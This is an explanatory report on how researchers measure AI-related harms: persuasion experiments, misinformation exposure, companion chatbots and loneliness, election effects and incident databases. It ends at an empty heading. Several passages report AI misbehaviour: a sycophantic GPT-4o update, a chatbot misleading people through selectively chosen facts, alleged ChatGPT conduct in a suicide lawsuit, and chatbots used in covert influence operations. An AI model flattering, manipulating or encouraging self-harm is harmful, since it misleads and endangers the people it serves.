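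Imagine a town of 2,000 people where nobody believes a certain rumour. Researchers randomly assign 1,000 of them to use a chatbot that argues for it, and the chatbot convinces 200. With *r* = 0.2, these people and their converts convince another 50, 25 in each group. The researchers then find 225 believers in the treatment group and 25 in the control group, a difference of 20 percentage points. This difference measures only the chatbot's direct effect, because the rumour spread equally to both groups. If all 2,000 people had used the chatbot, there would have been 400 direct converts and 100 indirect ones, or 25% of the town. The experiment misses a fifth of the total effect, and it would miss more if *r* were higher.

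Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole communities, such as villages or schools, so that either everyone in a community gets the treatment or nobody does. People then mostly spread the message within their own community, so the comparison between communities includes the effect of that spread. On a social network, researchers can instead divide users into clusters with many connections inside them and few between them, though some of the message will still spread from one cluster to another.

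A two-stage design can separate the direct effect from the spread. Researchers first choose at random which communities get any treatment, then choose at random who gets it within those communities. In the invented example, a second town without the chatbot would have no believers. The 25 believers in the first town's control group must then have come from spread, and the researchers could calculate *r*.

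Randomising whole communities gives a less precise estimate than randomising the same number of people individually. People in the same community resemble each other, so the hundredth person from one town adds less information than the first person from a new one. With *m* people per community and a correlation *ρ* between their answers, the effective sample size is the number of participants divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. For 20 towns of 100 people and a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the estimate from 2,000 participants is about as precise as one from 336 people randomised individually.

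Hou and colleagues (2025), cited by Costello and colleagues, ran such a trial with a chatbot, randomising clusters of participants to test whether it could encourage parents to have their daughters vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. This design is much harder to justify for a harmful message, because researchers can correct a participant's false belief at the end of a session but can't reach a stranger whom the participant told about it. Randomising corrections in communities where a rumour is already circulating would be more defensible.

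The eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues recruited fewer than one in a thousand of the voters it invited, so few participants are likely to have known one another. This protected the control group, but it also meant the experiment could not have detected people passing the chatbot's arguments on to friends, most of whom were not in the study.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

When researchers can't run an experiment on a whole society, they can measure a message's effect on volunteers and multiply it by the number of people who saw the message. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand did this for stories about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook in a 2024 paper in *Science*. The stories came from the first three months of 2021, well before chatbots were widely used, but the same method would work for AI-made content.

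The researchers first measured persuasion. According to VaccineNation's summary of the paper, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing one false item lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. A second experiment tested 90 widely shared articles on 10,122 people. The only feature that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. Once the researchers controlled for that, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

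The researchers then used ratings from ordinary people and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links, and combined the predictions with Facebook's figures on how many users had seen each link. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the links had 2.7 billion views. That is nearly 12 views for each of Facebook's roughly 233 million American users. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation accounted for 8.7 million of those views, or 0.3%.

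A *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. Most people who saw the headline probably never opened the article, which said the cause of death was uncertain.

The estimated effects follow from this difference in exposure. CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, from a research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that flagged misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The smaller figure roughly matches the flagged links' views per user, about 0.037, multiplied by 1.5 points, which gives 0.056.

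Allen and colleagues estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the discouraging stories. A drop of 2.3 percentage points among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people, so they apparently allowed for many people not acting on their intentions.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Headlines have the same effect on someone scrolling through Facebook as on a survey participant who has to look at them.
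- The effects of 130 tested headlines are a good basis for predicting those of 13,206 links.
- The effects of repeated exposure add up. If the tenth worrying headline does less than the first, the total is too high.
- The change in intentions lasts until people have the chance to get vaccinated.

The product of the two averages would also be wrong if people who see a lot of discouraging stories react to them differently from the average participant. The evidence is fairly reassuring, since the effect of misinformation in the first experiment did not vary significantly with people's earlier intentions, age, gender or party.

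Researchers agree less about the size of the effect. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which a single piece of true or false information did not significantly change people's willingness to be vaccinated. This does not necessarily contradict Allen and colleagues, because an effect of 1.5 points is easy to miss without a very large sample. But with billions of exposures, the difference between an effect of 1.5 points and one of 0.5 points is millions of people.

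VaccineNation calls the result a lower bound because the data covered only links, not photos, videos or text posts. The data do undercount content, but the estimate could still be too high if people pay less attention to headlines on Facebook than in a survey. The comparison between flagged and unflagged stories is more reliable than the figure of 3 million, since most errors of this kind would affect both groups similarly.

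Chatbots can also mislead people with accurate claims. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. This restriction reduced its effect on belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because in 14.8% of conversations it did not argue for the theory at all. When it did, it kept 64% of its original effect, largely by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. Counting a chatbot's false statements would therefore miss part of its influence, just as counting flagged links missed most of the influence on Facebook.

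### Rating the potential of individual items

Most organisations that track AI-made falsehoods have neither Facebook's data nor the means to run experiments, so they assess the individual items. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact wrote with the University of Westminster, examines 112 videos, recordings, images and chatbot statements from January 2025 to March 2026. Full Fact says people in the UK saw them tens of millions of times.

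Full Fact judged 94 of the items substantially false or misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. It found that 46 items (41%) had a substantive potential to cause specific consequences, or had caused or contributed to them. The other 66 had little or no such potential. The consequences fall into eight fields, including violent unrest, financial loss through scams, damage to health, and abuse serious enough to affect someone's health or behaviour. In most cases, the people at risk were a large part of society rather than a particular person or group.

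The method comes from *Fake News*, in which Cunliffe-Jones studied 250 cases to separate false claims that could have serious consequences from those that could not. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* describes the model as a forecasting tool, which three fact-checking organisations tried in 2024. Fact-checkers can't examine every claim, and a forecast helps them decide what to check first.

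To show that a fake video contributed to a riot, someone would have to find out whether the rioters had seen it, whether they believed it, and whether they would have rioted anyway. Full Fact's total of 46 can't serve as a count of harmful events because it combines items that could have consequences (hazards, in the OECD's terms) with items that already had them (incidents). It also gives each item the same weight, although one may have had a hundred viewers and another several million.

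The 41% also can't be treated as a rate for all AI-made falsehoods, because Full Fact describes its dataset as a snapshot, not an exhaustive sample, and fact-checkers look for claims that seem important. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-made content now accounts for nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, but that share could rise because there are more AI fakes, they have become more prominent, or fact-checkers have become more interested in them.

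A sample made up entirely of AI-made falsehoods cannot show whether they spread further than other falsehoods. That comparison requires AI-made and human-made falsehoods chosen in the same way, from the same platform and period. It also requires counting how many people each one reached and adjusting for the size of the accounts that posted them. If AI fakes came mostly from small accounts, for instance, comparing views alone would understate how readily they spread.

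### How far influence operations break out

Nimmo designed the six-category Breakout Scale for covert political campaigns, or influence operations, that are still running. He considers it impractical to measure changes in public opinion during a campaign. Investigators can, however, observe whether the message spreads beyond the place where the campaign planted it, which it must do before it can influence anyone else.

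| Category | How far the message gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign on Twitter in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died out within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without any breakout | The pro-Chinese spam network whose accounts reacted only to each other |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before mainstream media reported it |
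| Four | Mainstream media | An Iranian operation's false story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent figures | WikiLeaks' offer to publish emails that Russian hackers had stolen from the Democratic Party |
| Six | A change in policy or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The resignation of the party's chair after the emails came out |

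A falsehood may have a high multiplier, *r*, within one community until everyone receptive has heard it. Each breakout then brings it to new people who might believe it. The scale records these breakouts, and investigators can apply it using public information, without estimating *r*.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) placed a campaign promoting a supposed research institute in Israel at the lower end of Category Three. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts, very probably run from Russia, that were part of the campaign. It checked 36 articles by the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Most of the campaign's social media posts had few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put another operation, which it called "Tech and Tariffs", in Category One, and its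 *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful breakout by a Chinese-origin campaign against American data centres.

These low ratings suggest that access to a capable chatbot is not enough to find an audience. But the ratings cover only operations that OpenAI caught, and a more skilful group might avoid detection and reach more people.

Nimmo is clear that the categories describe potential impact. A politician may repeat a campaign's message and persuade nobody. A higher category does not always mean a larger audience either, because a call for violence puts an operation in Category Six however few people see it. Even when a campaign brings people onto the streets, its success can be hard to judge. In May 2016 the IRA organised two opposing rallies in Houston, and a Facebook invitation encouraged people to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen people came to one side and about 60 to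 the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo could not tell whether the IRA had succeeded because he did not know what it wanted.

The scale works least well for campaigns that do not try to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* cites an April 2025 Anthropic report of a commercial service that used Claude to run fake personas promoting clients' political views. Anthropic said that such operations, which build relationships and join communities, need different measures from operations that seek a mass audience. A persona that spent months winning the trust of 50 people in one online group would stay in Category One even if it convinced all of them.

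## How can a harm be traced to AI once most people can use it?

Once a technology is in general use, researchers have trouble finding a control group. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users by OpenAI's count, and that a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day. People who still avoid chatbots probably differ from users in age, work and attitudes. AI may also affect them indirectly, through friends, doctors and employers who use it.

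Loneliness is one harm that is hard to trace to AI. In November 2026, 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* described a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Chatbots may have made them lonely, they may have turned to chatbots because they were lonely, or something else, such as moving to a new city, may have led to both.

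If lonely people are more likely to use chatbots as friends, loneliness can be much more common among users than non-users even when chatbots don't cause it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely and that chatbots have no effect on anyone. Half of the lonely people use a chatbot as a friend, compared with a quarter of the others. Of the 325 users, 150 (46%) are lonely, compared with 150 (22%) of the 675 non-users, so users are about twice as likely to be lonely.

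Researchers can compare users with non-users of the same age, income and family background, but this accounts only for the differences they have measured. Surveying the same people repeatedly shows whether the AI use or the harm came first, but not whether the AI use caused the harm. Someone whose relationship ends in March may start talking to a chatbot in April and feel loneliest in June, and the break-up could explain both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

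### Creating a comparison group after release

A company can withhold a feature, such as memory of past conversations, from a randomly chosen 5% of its users and compare them with the rest. This comparison assumes that people without the feature don't get it from a competing product and that the two groups don't affect each other. It measures the effect of that one feature, not of having a chatbot at all.

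Developers already run such comparisons to see which version of a product people prefer, but the results depend on what they measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its randomised tests had looked good because the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Asking those users about their mood or friendships might have produced different results.

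Outside researchers can't withhold a product that anyone can download, but they can encourage a randomly chosen group to use it. Suppose they give a random half of a sample a free subscription to a companion app, and 50% of that half use the app, compared with 30% of the other half. Three months later, average loneliness is 0.4 points higher in the half offered the subscription, on a scale from 0 to 100. The estimated effect on people who used the app only because of the offer, called the complier effect, is 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2 points. This calculation is wrong if the gift itself cheers people up, makes existing users spend more time on the app, or puts some people off an app they would otherwise have used.

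Paying people to stop using a product works the same way. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation raised their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The estimate applies to people willing to leave for about $100. Someone who depends heavily on a chatbot might refuse any offer, so this design could miss the users who most need studying.

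When a product reaches some places before others, researchers can use the places that don't have it yet as a control group. For example, one university might give its students a companion app in January and another the following September.

| Average loneliness, 0 to 100 | October | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| University A (app from January) | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| University B (no app until September) | 42 | 45 | +3 |

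By March, loneliness had risen by 5 points at University A and by 3 points at University B, where the cause may have been the winter or approaching exams. Subtracting University B's rise from University A's leaves an effect of 2 points for the app. Comparing the two universities only in March would miss this effect, because they were equally lonely by then, and comparing University A only with its own past would attribute all 5 points to the app. If 40% of University A's students used the app and the rest were unaffected, the effect per user was 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 points.

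This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that loneliness would have changed equally at both universities without the app. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether it changed equally in earlier years. If loneliness also rose 2 points more at University A than at University B in the previous winter, when neither had the app, the estimated effect disappears. The estimate would be too low if some students at University B had downloaded a similar app themselves.

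Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that did not yet. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. ChatGPT's launch doesn't allow the same comparison because it became available in most of the world on the same day in November 2022, but some of its features were released in stages. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past conversations, though not at first in the European Union or Britain.

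Outages and bans take a product away instead of introducing it. An outage is informative about a chatbot's effects if its timing is unrelated to how users were feeling and they don't switch to another chatbot. Even then, it shows what happens when people suddenly lose a chatbot, which may be very different from never having had one. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users felt that their companion had become someone else, and mourned it. Their distress was itself a harm and is good evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show whether the relationships had been bad for them before the change.

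A ban that covers only some users also provides a control group. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Researchers could compare how well-being changed among 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds over the following months. They would have to assume that nothing else affected the two ages differently in that period, and they would need to know how many 17-year-olds had lied about their age or moved to another service.

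### What randomised trials of chatbots have found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab collaborated on the first large trial of emotional effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups and had them use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The groups differed in how the chatbot communicated (by text, in a neutral voice or in an expressive voice) and in what participants were asked to discuss (personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked). Discussing personal matters left people slightly lonelier than discussing anything they liked, but tended to leave them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

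Fang and colleagues also found that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so this finding has the same weakness as the Gallup survey, even though it comes from a randomised trial. All nine groups used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using one makes people more or less lonely than not using one.

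Later trials included people without a chatbot. In *A longitudinal randomized control study of companion chatbot use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social lives. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues had new university students text with a supportive chatbot, text with a randomly chosen fellow student, or keep a short daily journal. After two weeks, texting another student reduced loneliness, but the chatbot did no better than the journal.

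Even so, people may feel better straight after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. This result is compatible with the longer trials if the relief wears off before the next survey.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested how much a chatbot's manner matters by varying how strongly it encouraged a relationship with its user. Across trials with 3,532 people, attachment was highest when the chatbot did this moderately and lower when it did so most strongly. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to people's emotional or social health, although many wanted to continue.

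A chatbot designed as a treatment can do much better. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues gave about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. Staff monitored the chatbot's conversations. Among participants with major depression, depression scores fell over four weeks by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. Without the waiting list, the researchers would have credited Therabot with the full 6.1 points instead of the 3.5-point difference between the groups.

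These trials give little support to the idea that using a chatbot for a few weeks makes the average adult lonelier. The loneliness in the Gallup study therefore probably comes largely from lonely people seeking out chatbots. But Gallup surveyed teenagers and young adults who had chosen to use AI as a friend, some perhaps for years, whereas most of the trials studied adults who used a chatbot for a month or less because researchers had asked them to. An average effect near zero could also hide people who became much worse off, and the trials are too small to detect rare and severe harms.

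### From a higher risk to one person's death

Even a perfect experiment would only measure AI's effect across a group, but a wrongful-death suit concerns what caused one person's death. American courts distinguish general causation, meaning that a product can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, meaning that it caused the harm in the case before the court.

Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people in a vulnerable group would die by suicide each year without chatbots, and that 12 do with them. If chatbots cause some deaths and prevent none, 2 of the 12 are due to them, so the chance that chatbots caused any particular death is one in six. A civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, and statistics alone would meet that standard only if the rate more than doubled, from 10 to over 20. In a group of 50 million people, the 2 extra deaths per 100,000 would be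 1,000 a year, yet no single family could prove its case from these figures.

The net increase can also understate how many deaths a chatbot causes. The chatbot might prevent 3 of the original 10 deaths by persuading people to seek help, and cause 5 others. There would still be 12 deaths, but the chatbot would have caused 5 of them, or 42%. A trial that measured only the death rate could not distinguish the two situations. Similarly, a chatbot that lowers the overall suicide rate could still have caused a particular death.

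Courts therefore need evidence about the individual. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It argued that he had shown signs of risk for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

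The two sides disagreed about the counterfactual, and the chat records can settle only part of that disagreement. They show what the chatbot wrote, how he replied and when, which is far more than epidemiologists usually know about one person's exposure, but they don't show what he would have done without it. A verdict against the company wouldn't necessarily mean that the chatbot was the main cause, because a court can hold a company liable if its product was one substantial factor among several. Another prominent case, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old Character.AI user, didn't resolve causation because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it in January 2026.

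### AI in the 2026 midterms

Elections have a clear outcome, but tracing it to AI is no easier, because everyone votes in the same information environment. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, and Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of them (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Campaigns spent $50,000 on this in the 2024 elections (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*).

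The estimates come from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. To find AI-made advertisements, the project looked for news reports about them, disclaimers, and visible signs of AI in the advertisements it monitors, according to *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). It had found at least 164 by early September. It calls its total an undercount because it would miss an AI-made advertisement without a disclaimer or visible flaws.

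The sum is also modest for American campaigns. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts advertising in Senate races alone at $463 million in the two weeks from 28 September to 11 October. The known AI advertisements from the whole election cycle cost about 40% of that.

Some campaigns also had chatbots text voters. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, from CBS News, describes chatbots that worked from campaign-approved material, could hold thousands of conversations a day, and recorded what voters cared about. Some chatbots also tried to change people's minds. In the campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 texted. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single overt conversation shifted a hypothetical vote by 21 percentage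 points. Even if each long exchange had been as effective, the campaign would have gained only about 36 to 71 votes from those 170 to 340 people.

Voters could also consult a chatbot themselves, but few did. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used one for information about the election. The political scientist Jonathan Nagler examined records of conversations and found that 5% to 18% of queries were political, and that people asked for facts much more often than for advice on how to vote. An audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton found that most answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate 92% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish, so errors might affect some groups more than others even if they are rare overall.

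In a field report on AI in the midterms, which Kotran quotes, Harvard's Ash Center also found "no standout stories of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular segment of voters" as of late October. A deepfake is an AI-made recording or image of someone doing or saying something they never did. The finding is evidence against a large, visible deception before the last days of the campaign, but it doesn't measure how many people deepfakes misled, because small effects scattered over many voters would not make a story.

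### What the polls can and cannot show

Tadepalli considers the election results the most compelling evidence against AI persuasion. If AI messages had changed minds, he argues, there should have been a late swing towards the side that sent them, which the polls would have partly missed. Republicans bought most of the AI advertising, so they should have done better than their polls. But the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

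A polling error is hard to trace to AI because it combines the effects of several causes, and AI can be one of them without determining the error's direction. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that national polls gave Democrats a lead of about 9 points and the result was about 14. At least three hypothetical combinations of causes would produce that 5-point gap.

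| Late effect of AI advertising | Change in the Democratic lead from AI | Error from all other causes | Total polling miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades some voters | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Backfires | +1 | 4 | 5 |

Choosing between them requires knowing the other errors to within a point, and pollsters don't agree on what went wrong. Morris attributes most of the miss to the models that pollsters use to guess who will vote. Kellner's *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong* (2026) attributes about half of it to a swing among young people that polls failed to capture. The size of the miss also depends on which polls one uses, since Morris's own final poll had Democrats ahead by 12. Errors of this kind can occur without AI. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes an *Atlantic* article noting that polls underestimated Donald Trump by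 about three points in 2016, long before campaigns had generative AI.

Timing weakens the argument further. The Wesleyan Media Project had already counted $137 million of AI advertising by mid-October, nearly three quarters of the eventual total. If those advertisements had lastingly changed minds, the final weeks' polls would have picked up the change and the forecast would have included it. Only an effect that came after the last polls could then have contributed to the forecast's error.

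The third row of the table is a real possibility because Democrats made AI advertising an issue. Shuham describes a commercial in which James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, walked among televisions showing AI-made attacks on him and accused his opponent of lying. Talarico won, although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election, as Javaid notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). His victory doesn't show that the attacks failed or backfired, since he might have won by more or by less without them.

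The results do count against a large effect in the Republicans' favour, because other errors would have had to be even larger to hide it. Tadepalli's figures on replies to text messages are better evidence, since they show directly that few people engaged. But neither supports his broader conclusion that AI persuasion doesn't work outside experiments. Most of the spending he cites went on advertisements rather than conversations, and an AI-made video should be compared with the conventional one the campaign would otherwise have run.

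Campaigns could collect much better data by showing an AI-made advertisement in randomly chosen media markets and a conventional version of it in others, then comparing the votes. Without random assignment, researchers could compare places before and after AI advertisements began to air, but campaigns choose where to spend partly because they expect a race to change. In the two weeks the Wesleyan Media Project examined, 27% of Senate advertising in Texas was pro-Democratic, compared with 49% in Michigan, and the two states differ in many other ways. Researchers would also need figures for AI advertisements by market and date, not just a national total.

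Text messages are easier to randomise, but comparing voters who received them with voters who didn't would reveal little. If 1.7% of recipients reply and the conversation shifts their votes by 5 percentage points, the two groups would differ by less than a tenth of a point. A campaign could instead send everyone the same neutral opening message, then randomly assign those who reply to a chatbot that tries to persuade them or one that only asks for their opinions. With about 1,600 people in each group answering a later survey, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference. At a 1.7% reply rate, the campaign would have to text roughly 190,000 voters to fill both groups, and more if some of those who replied ignored the survey.

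## What do counts of AI incidents show?

Incident databases collect as many AI incidents as they can find. They are good evidence that certain kinds of harm happen, but their totals are a poor guide to whether AI is becoming more dangerous, although they are widely quoted as evidence of increasing harm. A total can rise simply because more people use AI or because journalists write about it more.

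### How a case gets into a database

The two best-known public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, depend mainly on news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit an article because they happen to have read it. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing entry or falls outside the database's scope.

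*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system, so the database covers more than harm that actually occurred. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power counts as a near harm, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't, because its own safeguard worked. The editors don't rule on whether an allegation is true.

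Entries also vary enormously in the scale of what they cover. Editors don't create an entry for every image or post in a campaign, and may record the whole campaign as one incident. An episode like Grok's, with millions of images, can therefore have as few entries as a single car crash.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, so later articles are likely to enter as separate events. A death that returns to the news when the family sues may therefore appear twice.

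In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. One recent hazard was a set of interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI could lead to human extinction. A recent incident was a lawsuit by parents who allege that Google's Gemini harms their children's education. The total is not a count of harms, because it includes warnings and untested claims.

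Many harms never reach either database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters a case has to pass. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record of it. The record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition.

Differences at each filter compound into a large bias. Suppose one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of six filters, and another has a 30% chance. The first has a 53% chance of ending up in the database, and the second has a 0.07% chance. If the two were equally common, the database would contain about 729 cases of the first for every case of the second.

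A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user easily makes it into incident counts, especially if it goes viral. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring system that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. None of those people can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist covers the story, and eventually the lender replaces the system. False beliefs are probably counted even less often, since people who don't know that a chatbot has misled them won't report it.

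### What a rising count can mean

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from an institute at Stanford University. That is a rise of 55%. To interpret it, one has to separate three quantities:

*reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported*

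If reports rise by half while use doubles and the share of incidents reported stays the same, incidents per use have fallen by a quarter (1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75). Other combinations of changes in use, reporting and incidents per use would produce the same rise in reports.

| Change in use | Change in incidents per use | Change in share reported | Change in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 0.75 | × 1 | × 1.5 |
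| × 1 | × 1.5 | × 1 | × 1.5 |
| × 1 | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |

Incidents actually rose by 55%, so if use doubled, incidents per use would have fallen by 22%. But no single measure of use fits a database that covers driverless cars and face recognition as well as chatbots. Chatbot use grew quickly. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025.

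Reporting is even harder to measure. The OECD's monitor recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using this share partly corrects for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it is still a crude measure because AI news also includes product launches and share prices. More coverage of those topics would lower the share even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

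The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, by their share of the coverage. These shares show where journalists' attention is moving, but a theme's share can fall while that type of harm grows.

The AI Index includes a survey of business leaders, which doesn't depend on news coverage. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents. Among those organisations, the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These figures also aren't adjusted for how much each organisation uses AI, and a company that uses AI for twice as many tasks has more opportunities for something to go wrong.

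### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology to distinguish AI becoming more harmful from AI becoming more widely used. They begin with a precise, four-part *monitoring question*. The table shows how they applied it to chatbots and self-harm.

| Part of the question | What it specifies | Self-harm case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
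| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages these thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year |

The question has to be this specific because a small change in wording changes the answer. A question about suicides among teenagers would leave out adults and nonfatal attempts, and would probably match very few entries in any database.

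The next step is to estimate the total harm and the total exposure in each of two periods. Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source.
- Tier 2 combines several partial sources. Incident databases can supply a minimum for the harm.
- Tier 3 relies on experts to give a plausible range.
- Tier 4 is abstention, for cases where the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

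There is good data on harm from driverless cars because American regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Companies reported 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But the researchers estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The mileage is a Tier 2 estimate, and the crash rates are no more reliable than that estimate.

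The available data don't support an estimate of the rate of AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies. An annual report on data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon counted 117 breaches at these companies in one year and 50 in the next, but the organisations that supply its data change from year to year, and no source records which breaches involved AI. The number of attempted attacks is also unknown, because attackers don't disclose them and failed attacks mostly go unreported.

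If both estimates are good enough, dividing the change in harm by the change in exposure gives the change in harm per exposure. The case then falls into one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

These labels show whether harm per exposure is rising or falling, but not by how much. A harm can be "mitigating" while the total number of people harmed goes up, if exposure grows faster than harm per exposure falls. The driverless cars are an example, since their crashes almost doubled. The researchers add that a full analysis would subtract the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same journeys.

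Comparing two periods cancels out a constant bias. If a database captures 10% of cases in both years, the ratio between the years is still correct. But if it captures 10% in the first year and 15% in the second, harm appears to rise by half even when the true number of cases is unchanged. News reporting on chatbots and suicide grew a great deal in 2025, so the assumption of a constant bias is weak for self-harm.

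### The self-harm case

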